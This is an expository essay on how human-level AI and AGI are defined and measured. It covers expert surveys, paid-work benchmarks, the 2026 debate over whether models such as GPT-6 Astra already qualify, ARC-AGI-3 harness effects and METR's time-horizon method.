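An economic standard must refer either to the jobs of a particular year or to the jobs people have when the test takes place. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, defined human-level machine intelligence as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks came from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Because the definition specifies 2019 workers, the standard would stay the same if accountants later got better or worse at their jobs. But the government regularly updates O\*NET, so a strictly fixed standard would also have to name the edition.

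In a report on AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser proposed a more detailed standard. A machine would have to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics "currently" lists, after no more than six months' training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He last revised the report in 2016, so "currently" could now mean either the 2016 list or the latest one, and the result might depend on which is used.

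A fixed list of jobs is better than an updated one for measuring progress in AI, because a higher score can only mean that machines can do more of the same work. But the list becomes less useful as it ages. Machines would do well on a list of the jobs of 1900, but we would learn little about whether they could replace programmers or nurses. Economists have a similar problem when they measure inflation, because a basket of goods from 1940 contains no smartphones.

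A current list of jobs is better for estimating how many of today's workers machines could replace. But a job drops off the list once machines take it over completely, because nobody is employed to do it, so machines get little credit for what they have already done. The jobs that remain are largely ones that machines can't yet do, or can't do cheaply enough. To that extent a current list resembles Rich's definition of AI as whatever people still do better, and machines may never score very highly on it, however capable they become.

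Muehlhauser also suggested changing the other details to suit the purpose. To gauge effects on the job market, he would ask when machines could replace the median worker in 70% of occupations at the same cost as a human, with up to a year's training. Someone worried about losing control of AI might instead choose a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and ask when a machine could match the top 10% of workers at any cost. A machine might meet this second standard while most people's jobs were still safe.

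### Why did two similar questions get such different dates?

Forecasts depend heavily on whether researchers are thinking about tasks or occupations. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Some forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI), and others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation ("full automation of labor"). The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

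This is odd because the two milestones are nearly the same. A job consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs.

The gap has appeared in every wave for which both figures are public. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports it for the first wave. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the most recent example, from the fourth wave. The organizers collected answers for that wave in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

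| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but they suggest several possible reasons. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This probably explains little of the gap, since respondents would have to expect an enormous disruption for it to add 69 years.

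The questions respondents had just answered are a more plausible cause. Before answering the question on full automation, respondents in that group gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Picturing the hardest case may have made full automation seem further away. Someone considering "every task" without such examples may think mostly of typical tasks. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. A future survey could test the effect of picturing the hardest case by asking half the respondents to name the hardest task before they give a date for HLMI.

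Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would replace everyone, although the instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, makes this mistake when it describes the full-automation forecast as one that requires economic deployment.

Forecasts also differ greatly depending on how people are asked to express them. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The 2047 date combines both sets of answers.

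Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the answers and treated the questions about tasks and occupations as one. Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, quotes the result that the median expert thinks full automation in this sense is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. That is a sensible summary if both questions describe the same event. The HLMI date alone can mislead, since a reader who saw only that date would think automation about 50% likely by then.

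The latest answers have other limits. Portfolio reports that the organizers invited 19,874 researchers and analyzed answers from 1,580. The organizers think the sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues where the organizers found participants. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, a long time in a field where the forecast date for HLMI became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

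Checking people's short-term predictions hasn't shown whose dates for HLMI are better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and the two groups predicted 2025 about equally well.

### Tests on paid work

Researchers can also test machines on samples of paid work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) derived more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Progress was mostly gradual and spread across many kinds of work. If it continues at the same pace, models will succeed at most such tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030.

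A gain of 10 points in little more than a year is far larger than the loss of less than 1 point a year from new jobs in the invented example. But Mertens and colleagues included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, and their projection is for work of "minimally sufficient" quality. Such work can be usable but worse than what an experienced worker would have written, so success on this test is closer to Nilsson's "acceptable" than to OpenAI's "outperform".

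GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, directly compares machines with professionals. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience contributed tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Other professionals then compared the machine's work with a person's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equaled or beat the person just under 48% of the time. By March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4. But the tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the machine gets one attempt. In a real job, people often have to work out what a client wants, notice that a file is missing, or revise a draft after a meeting.

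The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released five weeks after GDPval, tests AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects include architectural designs, animations and video games, and half took the freelancer more than 11 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. That result is from 2025 and is too old to show what agents can do at the end of 2026.

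The two sets of first results can still be compared because they came out weeks apart and tested AI from the same period. One suggested that machines were nearly level with professionals, and the other that they could do almost nothing a client would pay for. The gap is partly due to the kind of work, since many of the freelance projects involve three-dimensional models, video or sound, which machines handled badly. It is also partly due to the length of the projects. Suppose a project has ten steps, a machine gets each one right 70% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the machine completes the whole project only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the time. Real projects are more forgiving, since a machine can find and fix a mistake, but the example shows how a machine can do most tasks well and still fail at most jobs made up of those tasks.

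The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that depends on talking to the client or cooperating with a team. None of the three tests includes physical work, so they don't test whether a machine could do the work of the cleaners on Nilsson's list. They also sample from existing jobs, so a high score doesn't show how quickly a machine could learn a job that appears next year.

### When is a machine cheaper than a worker?

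The employment test and OpenAI's Charter don't mention cost. HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than workers, while Muehlhauser's limit would allow a machine that replaces a $40-an-hour worker to cost $400,000 an hour. His limit makes sense for finding out what machines can do, but no employer would use a machine that expensive for ordinary work.

AI Impacts (2014) observed that few computer applications at the time cost more than ten times as much to run as it would cost to employ a person. This suggested that a machine able to do a job at any price would soon do it at a competitive one. But AI Impacts cautioned that some applications cost more, and that the delay was hard to predict.

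Firms can also save money with machines that fall well short of the standard. Say a report takes a worker three hours at $40 an hour, or $120. A machine drafts one for $5, and the worker spends an hour checking it. If 30% of the drafts are useless and the worker has to start again, the average cost is

$5 + $40 + 0.3 × $120 = $81.

The firm saves about a third, even though the machine often fails and always needs supervision. It would save money as long as more than 37.5% of the drafts were usable. This supervised work would not count toward HLMI, which requires the machine to work unaided. AI can therefore change many jobs long before it meets the surveys' definition for any of them.

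Changes in wages can also move a standard based on cost. Suppose a machine does a job for $30 an hour and workers earn $40. The machine is cheaper, so some workers lose their jobs and others accept lower pay to keep theirs. If this competition lowers the wage to $25, the machine no longer qualifies as human-competitive, although it does the same work for the same price.

### Jobs in which customers want a person

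Some customers will pay extra for a human waiter, and chess fans still follow human champions even though a phone can easily beat them. Respondents to the 2019 survey were told to ignore tasks that law or culture restricts to people, such as serving on a jury. The HLMI definition excludes less, because it has respondents ignore only the *aspects* of a task for which being human is an advantage. A waiter's work still counts, but the pleasure some diners take in being served by a person does not.

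It isn't always clear which aspects of a job depend on the worker being human. A patient might refuse an AI therapist because they believe only a person can really sympathize, or because they expect worse advice. The definition of HLMI excludes the first reason because it is about being human, but the second is about quality and would disappear if the advice turned out to be better. Many patients probably couldn't say which reason mattered more, and their preferences may change as they get used to machines.

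Services that people want from another person may become a larger part of the economy. Autor and colleagues attribute many new job titles, including "tattooer", "hypnotherapist" and "drama therapist", to changing tastes and incomes rather than technology. They also find that personal services have been an important source of new jobs since 1980 for people without a college degree. If machines make most other things cheap, people may spend more on services they want from a person.

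OpenAI's Charter makes no exception for services that customers prefer a person to provide. Suppose these services eventually account for 60% of all spending on work, and machines do everything else better than people. If that preference counts as part of the service, machines would outperform people at only 40% of economically valuable work and would not be AGI by the Charter's definition. The same machines could meet the surveys' definition of HLMI, which leaves that preference out.

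## Do present AI systems meet the human standard?

In February 2026, four researchers argued in *Nature* that AI systems already had human-level general intelligence. Seven months later, OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president said he thought AGI had arrived. Other experts rejected both claims, often without disputing what the models could do.

### The argument in *Nature*

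Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They require breadth (ability in areas as different as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each), but set no exact threshold for either. People clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly lack it, and Chen and colleagues think we can recognize such cases without knowing where the boundary lies.

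Their argument is an inference to the best explanation. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check for understanding. We talk to the colleague, see which problems they can solve, and conclude that intelligence explains it best. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines in the same way, by evidence that accumulates. Erika Johnson, who summarized the article for UC San Diego, lists three tiers:

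- *Turing-test level*: basic literacy and adequate conversation
- *Expert level*: gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- *Superhuman level*: revolutionary scientific discoveries

Chen and colleagues concluded that the leading models had reached the first two. They don't require the third, because few people reach it and nobody doubts that the rest are intelligent.

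They also argue that several qualities people associate with intelligence are inessential. A machine doesn't need a body, since we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. It doesn't need goals of its own, because an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. It doesn't need to learn quickly either, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Making things up doesn't disqualify a machine, because people also have false memories.

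Many skeptics reply that language models only recombine patterns from their training text. If so, the models should fail at problems that are really new. Chen and colleagues accuse these skeptics of responding to each success by predicting failure just beyond what models can already do. This is a form of the AI effect in which skeptics revise a prediction instead of a definition. Later events have strengthened the charge. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by one of its models and not contained in any earlier text, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

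A more careful version of the skeptics' view appeared in the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). One participant thought that models can only interpolate, or fill in gaps between examples they have seen, but that most human work, including most science, is interpolation too. Another replied that the distinction between interpolating and going beyond the examples is hard to apply, because a model's inputs can vary in so many ways at once that almost any new input lies outside the range of the examples.

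### Did they change the definition along the way?

Daniel Story raised what seems the most damaging objection in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy website Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do. But when critics point out that people use their minds to control their bodies, Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body anthropocentric. Story found this puzzling because their own definition was already anthropocentric.

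The argument that present models meet the human standard starts with a task set *T* that contains almost every cognitive task people do, but replies to objections then remove tasks from it. Each removal may be reasonable, and "almost all" allows for some exceptions, but removing tasks can only help the machine. The final claim is that models match people at a shorter list of tasks, mostly ones that someone can set and answer in writing.

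Will Conner, another commenter, similarly suggested that an intelligence may be general partly *because* it can form and pursue new goals in unfamiliar situations. The oracle example assumes without argument that this is wrong. It also shows at most that an oracle would be intelligent, whereas the claim is about *general* intelligence.

A commenter on Leiter Reports objected that the comparison favors machines in another way. Chen and colleagues don't expect a model to match both the best physicist and the best number theorist, because no person masters both fields. But the model has far more memory, data and energy than any person, so the commenter would compare it with people who use the same energy and space. This would measure efficiency well, but a customer who needs a translation has little reason to care how much space the translator uses.

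### Are people and language models comparable?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing on Daily Nous, attacked the inference from good answers to intelligence. In principle, he argued, a huge table could list a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that looked up its replies there would pass any written test without being intelligent at all, so intelligence can't consist of giving good answers. Maudlin considers it irrelevant that no such table would fit in the universe. But it does matter if intelligence is inferred as the best explanation of good answers, because a table that can't exist can't be that explanation.

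Maudlin's second, stronger argument is that what we conclude from a machine's answers should depend on how it came to give them. We can usually judge fruit in a grocery store at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if we learned that skilled people had spent years making imitation fruit and that some of it might be on the shelf. Similarly, a perfect exam paper is less impressive if the student has seen the same questions on last year's paper. Models have been trained on an enormous amount of what people have published, so success on familiar kinds of exam shows less about them than it would about a person. Success on new problems is therefore stronger evidence, and models have recently done well on those.

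In *AI and the human mind*, a letter *Nature* published in reply, Vannacci (2026) objects that people and models are not comparable black boxes. Scientists don't fully understand how human minds produce behavior, and the concept of intelligence comes from people. Engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism already explains what models do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation.

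But knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain how it arrives at a correct proof, any more than knowing that brains consist of neurons explains how a mathematician does. Leon Bergen, one of the *Nature* article's four authors, told Johnson that researchers "do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. Vannacci's proposed standard is also very hard to meet, because it requires evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behavior. Presumably some mechanism accounts for everything a machine does, so a machine could fail this test simply because its designers understood it well.

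The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, denies that the dispute is about explaining evidence. He has three main objections to the definition. It is circular if "cognitive" tasks are defined as those that require intelligence. It is too broad to distinguish intelligence from mimicry, just as "a yellowish metal" is too broad to distinguish gold from pyrite. And it misses the essence of intelligence, because abilities such as mathematics and language only follow from being intelligent. For Feser, the essence is forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

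Feser compares AI to stage magic. However good a conjurer's tricks become, they aren't real magic, because sleight of hand can only simulate it. He argues that computers similarly respond to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning, so better programs only simulate intelligence more convincingly.

Chen and colleagues could avoid the circularity by listing the tasks. The analogy with magic is harder to assess, because it depends on the question being asked. A conjurer only seems to saw an assistant in half, but a program that seems to have translated a letter has translated it. Simulating a translation is no different from producing one if the question is whether machines can do what people do, but there may be a large difference if the question is whether the machine understands the letter.

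Feser can't be accused of moving the standard after each AI success, because no test result could count against Feser's view. Some of Feser's readers asked whether there was any task that computers would never be able to do, and what practical difference the argument made. Calling a system *human-competitive* is a claim about its results, which Feser could accept in full.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the *Nature* article, objects to the question itself. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. That seems right, although a reader still needs to know which abilities meet the human standard and which don't.

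### What OpenAI and Nvidia said about Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created. He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported the claim on the day of the release. In a later post, quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Brockman wrote of an "AGI era" that might begin with GPT-6 Astra, the model before it or the one after it.

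Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, announced in a post that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang has a commercial interest in the claim. According to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*, he also mentioned in the post the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors behind Astra and the need to get another 400,000 running. TechRadar also notes that he had announced AGI before and had recently called the term more or less meaningless.

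Huang could be right despite having an interest, but the larger problem is that neither he nor Brockman named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. This research society, which has its own conference and journal, therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the years, including Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and a test in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The society found no generally accepted test of AGI, and nobody had tested Astra on some of the proposed abilities. For the imitation game, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

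Astra's scores on other tests varied widely. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on a test of operating a computer; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating work. These scores are shares of tasks completed, so they don't by themselves show how Astra compares with people.

The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with everything OpenAI's systems had done. A stronger internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra helped put it in a form a computer could check. A company can truthfully say that its systems do both kinds of work, but the human standard for AGI normally applies to one system. What counts as one system isn't always obvious. A participant on Leiter Reports argued that the line between one GPT model and the next is largely branding.

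### Why did Astra get two scores on one test?

The most striking evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. Players must work out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. Before the launch, the non-profit ARC Prize, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A machine's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people, so a program that wins by trying everything scores badly.

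ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best result of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, returns the model's moves, and controls what the model can remember. The table shows some of the results at different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
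|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Models like Astra reason privately before each move. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The adapter preserved Astra's private reasoning between moves and condensed the record when a game grew long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why the harness matters so much, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth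 as much.

A person in the same situation would forget their reasoning after every move and have only a notepad to rely on. This might also explain why Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, though that is a guess. A model that doesn't reason privately has no such reasoning to lose between moves.

ARC Prize reports two scores for Astra, one with the standard harness and one with an adapter that let the model keep its reasoning between moves. The harness explains the gap between the scores, but the adapter gave Astra no hints about the games, so The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is wrong to make the gap sound like a trick. ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The adapter seems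 fairer for a comparison with people, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Even a score of 62.7% may match or exceed human level. ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that each person can solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra's score comes from a different set of games, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, and OpenAI would benefit from a low human figure. But the figures suggest that Astra, with either harness, did better than a typical member of the public.

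People were much cheaper. ARC Prize paid them about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, enough at those rates for more than 1,000 human attempts, and the test has far fewer games than that. Astra would fail on this task under the definition of HLMI in the surveys of AI researchers, which requires machines to be cheaper than workers.

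ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its position predates the result. It did have to give up its expectation that machines would keep needing more actions than people.

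### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of claims about AI, responded that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had drawn up for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence. The tasks are roughly these:

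- follow a new film, and a new novel, well enough to explain the plot and the characters' motives (two tasks)
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write biographies, and legal briefs, without making anything up (two tasks)
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description by a non-expert
- convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check
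- produce, with little human help, a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize (three tasks)

Business Today reports that Marcus put Astra's total at one or two. These are most likely the video games and the proofs, given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and its work on Navier–Stokes. Marcus is a party to the bet, and other judges might count more, since it is partly a matter of taste whether a brief is cogent or a novel deserves a Pulitzer.

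The threshold is also higher than it looks, because a machine that did the other seven tasks perfectly would still need to produce one of the three prizewinning works. Hardly any person could do that, and most people could not write the brief or the code either. Astra can therefore fail this test without casting much doubt on the argument of Chen and colleagues, who compare machines with ordinary people and don't require revolutionary discoveries.

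### Easy questions

At the other extreme, some tests consist of questions that almost anyone can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols.

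If consistency means four correct answers in a row, most of the fall to 86% may come from the scoring rule. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get four in a row right 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time. The same would happen to a person with the same accuracy, so a fair comparison has to hold people to the same rule. The choice of questions also puts the models at a disadvantage, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that some model had already got wrong. A test made up of things people get wrong, such as multiplying long numbers in their heads, would be biased against people.

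Still, the mistakes matter in practice, because an assistant that occasionally miscounts mugs may also misread a form, and an employer who has to check every answer saves less time. Kelly and colleagues argue that most tests measure a model's best performance without showing how often it fails at simple things.

The errors don't mean that machines see worse than people in general. *FlowBench* (November 2026) tests whether people and models can work out how a scene would change if something in it moved. On real photographs, Astra was right 94.2% of the time about relations such as which object is closer, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions about distances in centimeters, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. People often answered as if nothing had moved. On simulated scenes, however, they beat every model that had no special training for the task. People and models answered different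 selections of questions, so the figures are only a rough guide. Still, the results could be used to support either the claim that machines have passed people at visual reasoning or the claim that they haven't.

### One claim under several definitions

The people who made the term AGI popular don't agree about Astra either. Musser spoke to several of them in September for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas still thinks, as he did in 2023, that early language models were already AGI. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn more from far less reading. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Doing some of Goertzel's work faster than he can would meet many definitions of *human-competitive*, but it falls short of what he means by AGI.

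*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined such disagreements more systematically. It sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what they count as achieving AGI, and adds the view that the term is too empty for a yes-or-no answer. It then applies each to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

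| Kind of definition | What counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating people at a set of tasks | Passes |
| Economic | Doing people's paid work | Undecided without evidence that machines replace workers |
| Levels of ability | Reaching a stated grade of breadth and performance | Fails |
| Psychometric | Matching people's range of mental abilities | Fails |
| Skill acquisition | Learning new skills efficiently | Fails |
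| Deflationary | Nothing, because the term is too empty | No verdict |

The claim holds only under the performance family of definitions, which is also the vaguest. Aguilera Briones rates this family low for breadth, for leaving open whether a machine must act on its own, and for not specifying which people it has to beat. Whoever makes the claim can choose both the tasks and the people the machine is compared with. The claim uses the same "well-educated adult" standard as Hendrycks and colleagues but omits their requirement that the machine match this adult's whole range of abilities.

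Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and says that others need to repeat the exercise. Some of the verdicts are also out of date because the evidence is from 2024 and 2025. The verdict on skill acquisition relied on a competition whose best entry solved 24% of an earlier set of ARC puzzles. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are far better, so someone repeating the analysis today might reach a different verdict, at least for games with fixed rules. The psychometric verdict relied on the weak long-term memory of 2025 models, so it needs new scores too.

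Such disputes may grow for a while as machines improve because, as the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out, a vague boundary matters more the closer you are to it. Suppose that reasonable definitions of AGI require anything from 60 to 95 points on some broad scale. A machine with 20 points fails all of them, so nobody needs to choose one. A machine with 80 meets some and fails others, so whether it counts as AGI depends on the definition. A machine with more than 95 meets them all, and the choice no longer matters.

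Present systems seem to be in the middle range. Aguilera Briones worries that whoever sets the definition can influence investment and decide when regulations or contracts take effect. A law or contract that depends on AGI should therefore specify a test before machines get close to passing it, because once they do, each side will know which definition favors it.

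## Can the standard be held still, or defined without people?

Specifying a test in advance helps only if the test still means the same thing when a machine takes it. One way to ensure this is to fix every part of the human standard as of a particular date. Another is to define intelligence without mentioning people.

### A standard with a date

A fully dated claim might read: "In June 2026 this system, at no more than $50 a task, did at least as well on these 300 tasks as the median of 200 licensed accountants working without AI." Later changes in people can't affect whether this claim is true, as with the survey definition tied to the workers of 2019.

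The test can still become too easy, with machines answering almost every question correctly. Researchers then need harder questions, and scores on the new test aren't comparable to scores on the old one. Test publishers solve this by including some of the same questions in both tests. Unlike re-norming, this preserves the old scale.

Suppose a sample of adults averages 60% on a test in 2020, and another sample averages 60% on a new test in 2030. The tests share 20 questions, of which the first sample got an average of 12 right and the second got 14. People have therefore improved by about 10 percentage points, and the new test must be about 10 points harder. A machine that scores 60% on the new test would have scored roughly 70% on the old one.

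This works only if the shared questions stay equally hard. A question about telephone directories gets harder for people who have never seen one, and a question gets easier for machines if the answer leaks into their training data. The shared questions also stop being useful once every machine gets all of them right, which happens quickly with AI tests. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that AI tests need replacing within months, whereas tests for people last decades.

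### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a person, which gives a scale with no upper limit. Its method has four steps.

1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research. METR records how long the successful attempts took, and estimates the time for tasks that nobody has attempted.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks.
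3. METR fits a curve for how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* is the human time, the curve is *P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*), where *β* controls how steeply it falls.
4. *H*, the length at which the system succeeds half the time, is its 50% *time horizon*.

If *H* is 4 hours and *β* is 1, the system succeeds at half of 4-hour tasks, 80% of 1-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon is measured by how long a person takes, and the system usually finishes much faster.

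In a January note on the method's limits, one of its main developers at METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, released two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The METR developer trusts the long-run trend, a doubling every six or seven months, more than the figure for any one system. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves would lower recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

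The choice of people matters here too. METR's professionals know the field but not the particular task, like a new contractor. Engineers at the leading AI companies would finish the same tasks faster, so the tasks would count as shorter and the horizons would be lower. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample is very small and drawn from METR's own peers.

A task's measured length also depends on how METR treats people who fail. Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours, and two others give up after 10. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which makes this a 4-hour task. If the two failures counted as taking more than 10 hours, the median would make it an 8-hour task. METR leaves failures out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, which is defensible.

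It is also unclear what time horizon would count as human-level, because people too fail more often at long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* favors comparing machines' success rate with people's at each task length. That seems better for deciding whether a machine has reached the human standard, though it needs good data on failures.

Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes people don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

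### What if people with AI become faster?

An hour of human work is a fixed unit only if people keep working at the same speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

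This was one task, and nobody did it without AI. But suppose METR had timed all its tasks with people who used Opus 4.6, then timed them again with people who used Fable 5, and found the same difference on every task. An 8-hour task would become a 4.4-hour task, so the horizon of an unchanged machine would fall from 8 hours to 4.4. If horizons double every six or seven months, that drop would cancel out five or six months of progress.

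Timing people who have the latest AI eventually leads to absurd results, because the more work they can hand over to a machine, the less able it seems. If a machine can do any task that takes an unaided professional up to 40 hours, a professional who has it needs perhaps 10 minutes to give it instructions and check the result. Measured in that professional's time, the machine's horizon is about 10 minutes rather than 40 hours.

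It is therefore better to define the unit as an hour of unaided work by a professional in a particular year, but this is hard to measure. Cotra points out that human times for long tasks are guessed more often than measured. Few people will want to spend weeks on a task without AI just to provide a baseline, and those who still work without it may not be typical of the profession. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

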